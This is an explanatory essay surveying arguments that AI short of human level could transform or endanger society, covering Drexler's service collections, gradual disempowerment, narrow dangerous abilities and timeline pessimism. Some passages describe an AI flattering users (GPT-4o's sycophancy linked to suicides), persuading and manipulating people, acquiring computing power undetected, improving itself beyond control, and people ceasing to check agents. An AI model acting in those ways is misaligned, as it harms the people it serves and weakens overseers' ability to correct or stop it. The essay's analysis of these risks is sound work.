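The idea of separate services comes largely from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that a growing collection of specialised AI services could do everything people expected of a single general machine. He called the finished collection "comprehensive AI services".

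Drexler's scheme is modelled on a large company. A firm that builds chemical plants employs chemists, engineers and accountants, who can learn their trades separately because each needs little of what the others know. Managers divide the work and combine the results. Similarly, some AI services do the specialised work and others do the managing.

The system must then work out which service should handle a given task. Drexler suggested describing every task and every service by a long list of numbers, or vector, and training the system so that a task's vector, t, lies close to the vector, s, of a service that can do it. One common measure of closeness is

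similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. A value near 1 means a close match, and a value near 0 means little relation. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already matched customers to products with a method of this kind. Its algorithm could pick the 100 closest items from more than ten million within milliseconds.

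When no existing service is close enough to the task, the system passes it to a slower service that trains a new specialist. If that fails, the task goes to services that do AI research and look for a new design. The collection can therefore extend itself to unfamiliar work, which the Kludge AI that MIRI imagined could not do.

This also means that the finished collection would itself be general. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a 2019 workshop, Drexler wrote that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". If so, comprehensive services are a way of building AI at or above human level out of limited parts, and they do not show that society can be transformed without human-level AI. The unfinished collection is more relevant, because it might take over a great deal of work while still lacking many human abilities.

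*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) updates the idea for language-model agents and calls the result "patchwork AGI". Suppose a client wants a report on a company's finances. One agent takes the request and sends a second to search for news and official filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends in those figures. The first agent then writes the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

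Companies have a reason to work this way because a cheap specialized model is often good enough for a task that would be expensive to run on a frontier model. Shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, make it easier for agents to find tools and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues expect that if connecting agents remains costly, networks will stay sparse and general ability will emerge late. If connecting them becomes nearly free, ability could rise quickly, especially after someone introduces a better coordinating agent. There might be no clear moment when AGI arrives, because each agent on its own would still fail a test for it.

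### Who joins the services up?

The coordinating agent is the weak point of the proposal. Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that combining specialists to perform new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world. To run a large project, a coordinator would also have to plan over long periods and notice when the plan was going wrong. A "service" that could do all this would look very much like the general system Drexler hoped to do without. Drexler could split the coordinator into smaller services too, but someone or something would have to coordinate those.

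Some tasks are also hard to divide. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it along the way. It is unclear how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay. And if many services need the same basic abilities, such as reasoning or learning a new task quickly, building those abilities into one system may be more efficient.

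The history of language models supports Ngo on this last point. One model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers then adapt it to particular jobs. Looking back four years later, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services.

Researchers still work with teams of agents, though. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models organisations in which members with complementary skills achieve more than any one of them could. It also reports that OpenAI researchers had trouble coordinating thousands of agents on open mathematical problems. In training, the agents tend to settle into working independently and do not divide the labour well. Getting agents to work together is therefore still a practical problem, even when each one has fairly broad abilities.

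Ngo nevertheless agrees with much of the case for early change. AI services might well replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs significantly before any single system is superhuman at nearly everything. A program could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. If the same happened across most professions, society could change massively. Ngo's criticism is mainly about what happens after that, when unified systems might overtake the collection of AI services.

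### Early changes that alter what follows

Forethought's argument from December 2025 requires only that AI's first effects change the conditions in which later effects arrive, for instance by altering who holds power or what tools people have. These first effects can be smaller than those of the industrial revolution.

On the "turbocharged economy" path, where growth and research speed up first, some owners become extraordinarily rich while many workers lose their jobs. By the time AGI arrives, people have learned by trial and error how to manage capable agents, but governments may be struggling to keep up and different groups may be in charge.

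On the "epistemics first" path, AI running in the background of search engines and social platforms influences which information people see and trust. Leaders who used good systems would understand their situation better than anyone can today, and agreements between large groups might become easier. With bad systems, many people's own assistants could mislead them. In either case, society's institutions and habits would have changed from those of 2025 by the time it faced human-level AI.

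Forethought concludes that someone who prepares only for AGI is implicitly betting that little will change before it arrives, as in the silent intelligence explosion. If that bet is wrong, their plans may depend on governments or ways of making decisions that no longer work as expected.

If technology rarely improves in large jumps, as Forethought assumes, AI should be able to do a great deal before it matches people. But this stage might last only two years, ending before hospitals and courts have changed how they work.

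Forethought's argument therefore also depends on fast adoption, and its *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the same essay, gives several reasons why adoption could be fast. New tools can spread through products people already have, as spam filters did through email. Others need only a few direct users. If journalists consulted automated forecasts, for example, their readers would benefit. About three years after ChatGPT's launch, about a billion people were using chatbots every week. Even enthusiasts can underestimate such growth. A 1991 article in favour of publishing linked documents on computers suggested that the practice might not reach an audience like television's for a long time, "perhaps never". Weekly use is a poor measure of social change, however, because it counts someone who asks a chatbot for recipes the same as someone who uses it to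 do half their job.

Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, sees only two plausible outcomes. Either AI progress slows or stops, or superintelligent AI makes the future radically strange, with digital minds and machines that copy themselves across space. Dickens was criticising animal-welfare campaigners who plan for AI as if it were a technology like the steam engine. Forethought could accept that AI ends up transforming the world this radically, since its turbocharged economy also leads to an intelligence explosion. They disagree about whether anything important enough to plan for happens before then, which depends mostly on how long the transition takes.

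### One dangerous ability

A single ability may be enough for enormous harm, as in Jones's example of an attack on the financial system. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that if progress remains uneven, the first risks to society as a whole will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre everywhere else. A malicious expert could use a model with strong biological abilities to develop a new weapon, even if the model could not hold a conversation or understand politics and had no goals of its own.

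This works because the human attacker makes up for what the AI lacks by choosing the target, obtaining the materials and doing the laboratory work, while the AI provides the missing expertise. But the attack is then limited by what the attacker can do. Someone with a perfect design for a virus may still fail to grow it. Cyberattacks are less limited in this way, because most of the work happens on computers and the same software can attack many targets at once.

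Transformer also points to harms that have already begun. AI has upended the job market for translators, and the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o may have contributed to several suicides. The article acknowledges that these harms, though serious, are not on the scale people have in mind when they debate catastrophe. It also accepts that one major risk, the loss of human control over AI, depends on AGI.

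Ngo has described another danger, AI that is very good at persuasion, which need not be an agent or have general intelligence. A machine might learn to persuade well because many people can give detailed feedback on what moves them, persuading one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough for the data to stay useful. Such a system might succeed without winning arguments, by manipulating emotions, perhaps with a face and voice chosen to suit the listener.

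Ngo distinguishes mass propaganda, such as a political campaign might use, from much stronger manipulation of particular people, such as a politician whose vote someone wants. Ngo expects quick action against targeted manipulation because its victims would be powerful and because it would have to involve unusual behaviour that others could detect. Propaganda would affect each person less but be harder to stop, and it could inflame political divisions and help an authoritarian movement take power.

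AI could then help the movement keep power. A dictator needs police, officials and informers, and any of them may refuse an order. The more of their work AI does, the fewer people need to stay loyal. Ngo calls these ideas very speculative. Recent trials of AI persuasion have tested part of the first step, but not whether persuasion on this scale could overturn a political system.

### Does the case stretch "transformative"?

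The case for narrow AI is easy to make if changing one field counts as large social change. Nuclear weapons permanently altered relations between great powers, but most people went on working, travelling and raising children much as before, so this was not a transformation by the standard of the industrial revolution. A change can also be irreversible without being large. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves mention the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and is still almost impossible to replace, though few people would call it a turning point in history.

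Defenders can answer that some technologies ranked at the lowest level may belong higher. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that their scheme could understate surveillance and autonomous weapons, if surveillance led to lasting authoritarian rule or the weapons led to an unprecedented war between great powers. Either outcome could change human life as much as the industrial revolution did. This answer meets the higher standard, but only by relying on events whose probability nobody can estimate well. Most of the narrow case's examples of peaceful change reach the level of electricity at best.

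Forethought can reply that what we call the early changes doesn't matter, as long as they affect how society handles the later ones. That is a reasonable defence of paying attention to the early changes, but it is a more modest claim than saying that uneven AI can bring about a new industrial revolution. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Do the examples quietly assume breadth?

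Several supposedly narrow systems require broad knowledge. Persuasion, for example, requires knowledge of language, customs and what the listener cares about. Drexler's favourite example of a safe, specialised service was translation, and he thought that knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry could improve it. Chess programs and AlphaFold really are narrow, but chess programs did not transform society, and AlphaFold handles one step in a long process that people and other machines must complete.

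Drexler replies that a system can have broad knowledge without performing a broad range of tasks. A translation system may contain knowledge of chemistry and still only translate. This is a good answer to worries about safety, one of his chief concerns, but it does less to show that narrow AI could come first. If a first-rate translation system has to learn much of what people know, engineers may not be able to build it long before human-level AI.

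Another reply is that people can supply the breadth that narrow AI lacks, as scientists do when they use AlphaFold. But human labour still limits the gains, as the bottleneck argument implies. The reply is stronger for political power and deliberate harm, where a small group with one exceptional tool may be enough.

Those who think uneven AI is enough can accept that early change needs some breadth. The frontier systems of 2026 are already broad, and the recent successes in mathematics have come largely from language models that can also do many other things. The need for breadth therefore counts against narrow AI much more than against uneven AI. The effects of uneven AI depend on where its gaps are. A system that is very good at finding flaws in software but very bad at lifting patients could endanger a hospital's computers years before it relieved any of the nurses.

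## The case that self-directed AI could matter while still below human level

An AI system's effects depend on how capable it is and how much people let it do unchecked. A mediocre program with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a far more capable one that only answers questions. Some people therefore expect modestly capable software to have large social effects if enough of it acts without anyone approving each step.

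In an interview with Alexander Kruel, the computer scientist John Tromp said he believed computers would master only well-defined, specialised tasks within his lifetime. But he thought research on AI risk would matter more as people gave computers more control over critical industrial, medical and economic processes. He saw little risk as long as computers only assisted the people in control.

### From one agent to a million

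An AI can pursue a goal without all-round ability, as driverless cars show. It only has to keep track of the goal, choose its next action and check whether the action worked. The neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio points out in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that turning a chatbot into an agent is also easy. His example is Auto-GPT, a program that fed a language model's answers back to it as new instructions so that it kept working towards a goal.

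Software is also fast and easy to copy. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*, training a human expert takes years, while running another copy of an AI system takes only computing power. The copies can work day and night, anywhere in the world.

People lose most of this speed if they check every step. An agent that drafts a purchase order in two seconds and then waits two hours for a manager's approval is about as slow as the manager. In the bottleneck argument, human work limits what machines can contribute, but that limit also gives people a reason to stop checking. The manager might start by approving orders in batches, then look only at the large ones, and eventually give the agent a budget and stop reviewing its orders.

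Copies of one model also share its faults, so ten thousand of them are likely to misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, whereas human clerks make different mistakes on different days. Bengio notes that computers can exchange trillions of learned parameters, while people share knowledge through language at a few bits per second. This lets machines learn from one another very quickly, but it could spread an error just as fast.

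Finally, competition rewards people who delegate more to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to those that don't. Peter Gacs told Kruel a story he had made up almost forty years earlier, in which the United States and the Soviet Union go to war and both governments ask their computers what to do. The Soviet computer recommends dropping the first bomb on the Kremlin, and the American one recommends the Pentagon. The Americans have too much common sense to obey, but the more disciplined Soviets do. Both computers were right, so the Soviets win, and machines rule from then on. Gacs meant this as a sped-up version of a process in which people hand over decisions day by day because they gain from it.

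In the story, the computers give good advice. Competition pushes firms less reliably to delegate to agents that make mistakes, because a firm whose agents keep losing its money will go back to checking them. Delegating to weak agents is worthwhile only if their mistakes cost less than checking would, or if the mistakes harm somebody else. If a landlord's agent wrongly turns away one tenant in fifty, the landlord may hardly notice. Social harm from weak agents therefore seems most likely where the errors don't hurt the people who deploy them.

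### An illustrative calculation

Rare errors can add up across many agents. As a hypothetical example, suppose one million agents each take 100 consequential actions a day, such as sending a payment or changing a medical record. If one action in 100,000 is harmful and checks miss 10% of the harmful ones, about 100 harmful actions go uncaught each day.

1,000,000 × 100 × 1/100,000 × 10% = 100 uncaught harmful actions a day

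A person working at the same pace and error rate would do something harmful about once every three years, which most employers would consider an excellent record. The number of agents affects the result most because it is the largest term and the one competition is most likely to increase. But because the terms multiply, a tenfold fall in any of them cuts the total tenfold.

| Change from the starting assumptions | Uncaught harmful actions a day |
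|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Ten times as many agents | 1,000 |
| One action in 1,000,000 is harmful | 10 |
| Checks miss 1% of harmful actions | 10 |
| Each agent takes 20 consequential actions a day | 20 |
| Ten times as many agents, and one action in 1,000,000 is harmful | 100 |

Developers can lower the error rate through better training, though the last row shows that growth in the number of agents could cancel the gain. Owners can reduce the number of consequential actions by restricting access, for instance by letting an agent prepare payments but not send them. Better checking is harder to achieve with human reviewers. At one minute per action, reviewing all 100 million would take more than 200,000 people working eight-hour days, or about one reviewer for every five agents. Automated checks are much cheaper, but a checker built on the same model as the agents may miss the same errors.

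Some or all of this total may replace harm that people used to cause. If the clerks who used to do this work caused harm once in 10,000 actions, and their supervisors missed the same share of those harmful actions, the agents would have reduced harm by 90%. The total is more worrying when agents do new kinds of work or act far more often than the people they replaced.

The average also doesn't measure how harmful each action is or when the actions happen. Suppose the agents behave perfectly on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day they all face a situation they can't handle, and each makes the same mistake once. The average is still 100 uncaught harmful actions a day, but all 100,000 happen at once. A bank or hospital might not survive that day, even if it could easily absorb its share of 100 harmful actions a day.

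### Stupid AI and the sorcerer's apprentice

Versions of this concern are older than language models. Peter Bentley told Kruel that there was "no danger from clever AI", only from AI so stupid that it killed people by accident. If AI ever caused human extinction, he thought, it would most likely be because it was too stupid "and we relied on it too much". On his view, AI becomes less dangerous as it becomes more capable, the opposite of what most people who worry about AI believe. Bentley did not expect AI to cause extinction, however. He wished researchers were on track to build something as clever as a frog, and worried more about people becoming completely dependent on their gadgets.

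Readers of the interviews quoted another respondent, the AI researcher William Uther, who expected problems less like *The Terminator* and more like "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". In the Disney version, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, can't make it stop, and causes a flood. When he chops up the broom, each piece becomes a new broom and keeps fetching water. Nate Soares of MIRI uses the same film in Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator* to explain why AI can do harm without malice.

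Uther and Soares drew different conclusions from the comparison. Uther found such problems less worrying, because in general the AI would not be trying to hurt anyone. Soares was concerned with machines far more intelligent than people. The story seems to fit weak agents better. The broom understands only its order, and it does damage because it persists, it multiplies, and the only person in the room doesn't know how to stop it.

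### A slow loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, but more because these systems have always needed people to function. Nobody has seen what happens when that need disappears, so we may underestimate how much depends on it.

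In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers pay for it, and customers can pay because they earn money doing useful work themselves. If AI did most of that work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments funded mainly by oil tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. Culture also depends on people, since ideas that badly harm a community usually die out with it. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation whether or not people benefited from them.

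Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy of taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would make citizens depend on the government for their living just as the government stopped depending on them. Citizens would then have to trust the government more while having less power over it. Companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

In the milder version of the outcome, people stay rich but lose influence. The paper compares them to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the severe version, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks prosperous.

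This could all happen without a sudden jump in ability or a plan by AI systems to seize power, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked. But by the end, the full scenario assumes "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions". Such machines would pass Nilsson's employment test and probably meet the stricter definitions based on cost. So the scenario shows that a catastrophe could come gradually, but not that it could come from AI below human level.

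Citizens could lose some bargaining power earlier, since a government that gets half its revenue from AI profits needs them less than before. But the early losses might be small. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified economic model, wages rise while some tasks still need people and collapse only when automation is nearly complete. The largest loss of bargaining power therefore comes late, which is consistent with the bottleneck argument.

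Other gradual scenarios require less capable AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until a critical event triggers catastrophe, but it does not specify how competent the AI must be. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, summarises a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights make one another worse. AI with uneven abilities could contribute to all of these. However, it is hard to say how many moderate harms would cause a collapse, and societies have often withstood several at once.

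Jedlička mainly objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks people would interpret what was happening to them and organise against it. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology may open a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

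Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that people may notice and still fail, because the pressures come from several directions at once and the companies that gain from automation grow more powerful as it proceeds. This is a real difficulty for the opposition, but it doesn't show that the opposition would lose, since unions, churches and political parties can also reinforce one another.

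In Jedlička's alternative, a "social singularity", people's expectations of advanced AI could cause a sharp break in social life before that AI exists. People act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. If this is right, resistance might prevent gradual disempowerment but still produce large social change without human-level AI.

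### Do machines need ambitions?

Several of Kruel's interviewees rejected this whole line of thought because they saw no reason for a machine to want anything. Pat Hayes argued that a manufactured system would have no emotional attitude towards people, friendly or hostile, and no lust for power unless somebody deliberately built one in. He imagined a superintelligent question-answering system as an unworldly scholar who thinks about whatever people ask, with no wish to change the world and no means of doing so.

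Eray Özkural, another computer scientist, added that hardly anyone needs a machine with a will of its own. A bartender does not need to solve problems in general relativity, and a robot that rescues people from fires does not need to be able to contemplate what to do with the human race. Science needs AI that solves problems on demand, which can be an ordinary computer program without a body or independent goals. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that the urge to dominate others comes from a survival instinct, which animals evolved but AI never had to evolve.

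These are good arguments against expecting machines to develop human-like ambitions. They are weaker against the concern that an agent with no ambitions could cause harm while carrying out an order, for example by emptying a warehouse because of a typo. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) draws this distinction between the risks of autonomous decision-making by algorithms and those of human-style antisocial dispositions. In Totschnig's terms, Hayes and Özkural deny that machines will have strong autonomy, but the argument about a million agents requires only weak autonomy.

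Özkural's point about usefulness applies to both kinds, since people could choose not to build agents. But one reader replied that keeping a person involved in every decision would be too slow. Laurent Orseau, who works on the theory of general AI, thought a system that could only answer questions would be the safest design, but that it could not learn on its own and might never become as intelligent as its users wanted. Companies now run large numbers of agents, even if few uses need them. Özkural may still have been right that a system that takes no actions would be enough for many purposes.

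### Would people catch weak agents?

A more direct objection is that people can stop a system less capable than they are, because it leaves traces and fails to foresee how investigators will respond. Uther thought that an off switch was easy to build and would deal with most *Terminator*-style problems, and that if somebody started a machine that aimed to destroy humanity, everyone else would destroy it quite quickly. Copying also helps defenders, because a developer who finds a fault in a model can correct every copy at once, whereas correcting one clerk's mistake may not stop other clerks from making it.

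Defenders of the argument therefore face a dilemma. If an agent can't outwit the people trying to stop it, they will succeed. If it can, it has probably reached human level in strategy, persuasion and other abilities that matter most, and is no longer a good example of AI below human level.

A self-directed AI below human level could do harm without a contest with people. People may not notice slightly unfair loan decisions for years, if at all, and they cannot reverse some damage even if they catch the agent immediately. An off switch is also less useful once people depend on the system. A hospital that no longer employs schedulers cannot simply turn off the software that plans its operations.

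Bengio compares self-directed AI to a virus, which has no intelligence but could in principle destroy humanity. The example shows that danger doesn't require intelligence, but viruses copy themselves without anyone's permission, and each variant that gets past our defences can spread. Most AI agents run on computers that somebody pays for and could disconnect. The comparison would be closer if agents could obtain their own computing power, but doing this for long without getting caught would take considerable skill.

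A weak agent could also become much more capable by improving itself. Stan Franklin put the probability of such a leap within hours or days at "essentially zero", including for sub-human AI. Uther doubted that even a human-level system could do it, and remarked that he had had an internet connection for years and was not superhuman yet. Their scepticism is a serious objection to scenarios in which a mediocre program suddenly escapes human control. It has little bearing on the million agents, which do not have to improve at all, or on slower improvement with people's help. Franklin also told XiXiDu that the probability of badly made AI wiping people out was tiny, but that the harm would be so great that the expected loss was hard to estimate.

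### Human aims and machine execution

People can also supply whatever a weak agent lacks, just as a malicious expert could fill the gaps in a narrow biological model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover concerns systems that combine advanced abilities, planning, and an understanding of how gaining power over people would serve their goals. But a general or a crime boss already knows how to plan and why power is useful, and could use machines that lack this knowledge to carry out their plans.

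Bengio includes this possibility in a formula for the risk from superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at a vast array of tasks:

risk = A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D)

A is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build such a system at a price a midsize company could afford. B is the probability that someone would deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic, and C is the probability that someone would instruct it in a way that made it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the probability that existing defences would protect us. If B and C are independent and both 20%, the middle term, which is the probability that at least one of them happens, is 36%. If Hayes is right about machine ambition and machines could never acquire dangerous aims of their own, C would be zero, but the middle term would still be 20%, so more than half of the risk would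 remain.

D should be higher for weaker AI, because there is less to defend against. But Bengio points out that a system that was good at language and poor at everything physical could still be dangerous, since it could manipulate or pay people to act for it. Criminals might carry out well-paid jobs without knowing the client was a machine.

Even if people supply all the strategy, as they do with other dangerous tools, self-direction matters because human attention is limited. One person can supervise only a few programs that need constant instructions, so a large operation needs many accomplices, any of whom might talk to the police. If agents chose their own intermediate steps, the same person could set thousands to work with a single instruction. The agents could be less capable than the accomplices, as long as enough of them succeeded.

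## The case that brain-inspired AI will not reach human level within two decades

Many researchers doubt that brain-inspired AI will reach human level within about twenty years, even though copying the human brain, the only known example of human-level intelligence, might seem the surest way to build a machine with the same abilities. Some of their reasons concern the brain itself, while others would apply to any attempt to build human-level AI, including the large language models of 2026, whose design takes little from neuroscience.

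### More than a count of connections

One rough measure of the brain's complexity is its number of synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to one another. The brain has about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) of them. If each synapse did the job of one weight, a single number in an artificial neural network, then a network with 10¹⁵ weights would be as complex as a brain.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this comparison is badly wrong. Synapses come in many varieties and each contains hundreds of proteins, which is far more complexity than storing one number should require. They also cite an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to predict the signals of a single nerve cell of a common type. Imitating the cell took about 1,000 artificial units and hundreds of thousands of weights.

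Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves also argued that the brain is harder to understand than a computer chip, in a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*. A chip's billions of transistors are identical, so someone who understands one understands them all. But evolution shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, so someone who understands the part that handles hearing may still know little about the part that plans a journey.

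In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil answers that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. The design is in the genome, which he says contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once we remove the repetition. Even at 100 million bytes, the brain has more than a million synapses for every bit. The genome can't list the connections one by one, so general rules, chance and experience must produce most of them.

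The genome's small size is a good reason not to infer a complicated design from a complicated brain. But short instructions can still be hard to carry out. The genome builds a brain only with the help of a living cell that can interpret it, and the child then spends years learning. We can estimate from the genome's size how much there is to find out, but not how long that will take.

### Does a mind like ours need a history like ours?

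Peter Bentley gave Alexander Kruel a different reason for doubt. The brain is the result of billions of years of evolution, across countless generations, environments and predators. Bentley thought an artificial brain could resemble ours only if it went through a very similar history. Otherwise it might be clever, but at different things.

Repeating that history on a computer looks hopeless. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train human-level AI, considering possibilities from the computation in one human lifetime to that of all the animals that have ever lived. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations.

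But engineers may not have to repeat evolution. Whole brain emulation would copy what evolution produced, and language models learn from text written by people whose brains evolution had already shaped. Machines with very different histories also sometimes arrive at human ideas. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe how it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and how researchers found quantities in its network much like those human players use, such as the balance of pieces.

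Chess has fixed rules that push any good player towards similar ideas, so AlphaZero doesn't show that the same would happen with friendship or humour. Bentley may be right that a machine without our history would never be much like us. But his argument is about resemblance, while most definitions of human-level AI require only that a machine do the work as well as we do.

### The complexity brake

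Allen and Greaves argued in 2011 that a "complexity brake" slows research on the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as we learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation. They were replying to Kurzweil, who expected accelerating progress to bring superhuman AI by 2045.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as faster computers. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by writing something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought each of these unlikely by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries, and he saw no sign that brain science or AI research was improving exponentially.

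Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objects that scanners let people model and simulate systems they don't understand, so a technician could in principle copy a brain as a photocopier copies a page of Greek. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this objection with a comparison to birds, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, since we would also need to know how the parts work together.

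The complexity brake slows emulation less than it slows a full understanding of the mind, because emulation needs no theory of intelligence. The brake still matters, because every newly discovered type of cell or synapse is one more thing the copy must get right.

Allen's argument has held up worst for software written from scratch. A lack of understanding has clearly not held back AI as much as he expected when he assumed that the complexity brake would slow AI research too. Developers trained large language models without understanding how the trained networks would work, and they still understand them poorly. AI Impacts had already objected that Allen gave too little evidence to judge whether progress was too slow to reach a particular goal by a particular date. Human-level AI might still take until after 2045.

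### An unknown technology

Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, compares AI research to flight. He likens the work that began in 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to the engine that made aeroplanes possible. In this analogy, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. No improvement to aeroplanes will take anyone there, so somebody has to invent rockets, which work on different principles.

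Brooks adds that we can't say how hard human-level AI will be, since we don't know what kind of technology it will require. He compares this to spaceflight, whose difficulty depends on gravity. On a planet of the same density but twice the Earth's diameter, gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't reach orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have shown whether such rockets would reach the Moon from Earth, because nobody knew how the energy in the fuel compared with the pull of the Earth.

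In surveys of experts, Brooks usually gives a date ten or twenty times further away than the next most pessimistic answer. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes a 2018 essay in which he guessed that human-level AI would take "hundreds of years". His precedents included gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected in 2015, and controlled nuclear fusion, which for more than sixty years had been predicted to be forty years away.

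These claims are in some tension. If we can't tell how hard a problem is, we should be less sure of any date for solving it, including one centuries away. Brooks needs the examples from physics to show that the likely answer is "late", and someone else could choose different examples. Brooks also admits to starting with the belief and finding the analogy afterwards.

A reader commenting on Brooks's essay points out another weakness in the Moon comparison. There is nothing of interest between the Earth and the Moon, but there may be many useful machines between today's AI and human-level AI. Brooks would probably accept this, since he expects current methods to have "enormous economic, cultural, and geopolitical impact" even though he is pessimistic about human-level AI.

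### Few people are trying

Steve Potter told AI Impacts in 2015 that a robot butler able to convince you it was human would take more than a hundred years. He thought the brain was much more complex than Kurzweil appeared to believe. The butler would need a convincing body and manner as well as intelligence, so a machine could do nearly all intellectual work and still fail this test.

Besides the difficulty of understanding the brain, Potter cited how few neuroscientists want to create human-level AI. He guessed that about 20 of the roughly 30,000 people who attended the main neuroscience conference had that goal. Most of the others wanted to find out how something worked, such as hearing, without necessarily applying what they learned.

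Money was also short. The main American funder of medical research paid only for work on health, and the main funder of basic science might consider brain-inspired AI too applied. Potter did win a four-year grant to apply neuroscience to controlling electrical grids. But the team members spent much of their time teaching one another their subjects, and the grant paid for only one meeting a year.

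These obstacles could be overcome much faster than the complexity of the brain. Potter himself thought "very much more rapid progress" was possible if funding agencies changed their priorities. His figures explain why brain-inspired AI progressed slowly up to 2015, but they are weak evidence about the next twenty years, particularly now that AI companies have far more money than neuroscientists did then.

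### Ten steps to 2043

The most detailed numerical argument for pessimism is the 2023 essay by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who both worked in AI. It estimates the chance that AI of any design, brain-inspired or not, will do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. It uses the brain only to gauge how much computing that might take.

They list ten things that must happen and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all ten happen.

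| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 0.60 | 60% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 0.40 | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 0.16 | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 0.60 | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 0.46 | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 0.70 | 0.7% |
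| AI itself does not cause a delay | 0.90 | 0.7% |
| War does not delay it | 0.70 | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not delay it | 0.90 | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not delay it | 0.95 | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have doubts about the algorithms partly because progress has been slow on tasks that seem much easier than general intelligence. An ant has about 250,000 nerve cells in its central nervous system and can walk with very little practice, yet robots still struggled to walk after decades of research. They also collected 31 forecasts, going back to 1940, of when self-driving cars would arrive. By 2023, 27 of the forecasts had already proved too optimistic.

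The second step is that some learning has to happen in order. A chef improves by baking a soufflé, tasting it and changing the next one. A hundred robot chefs could bake a hundred soufflés at once, but they would all make the same mistakes. People need 20 or 30 years of such learning for many skilled jobs. If researchers in 2035 invented a machine that learned only as fast as people do, by 2043 it would have learned only as much as an eight-year-old child.

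Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for the first two steps multiply to a 24% chance of a less demanding goal, software that could learn nearly any human task quickly, whatever it cost to run. If we treat the first three steps as certain, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to about 10%. The remaining doubt comes from robots, factories, governments and disasters.

| Change to the estimate | Chance by 2043 |
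|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The last five steps are certain | 1.1% |
| The first two steps are certain | 1.7% |
| The cost step is certain | 2.5% |
| The first three steps are certain | 10% |
| The first four steps are certain | 17% |

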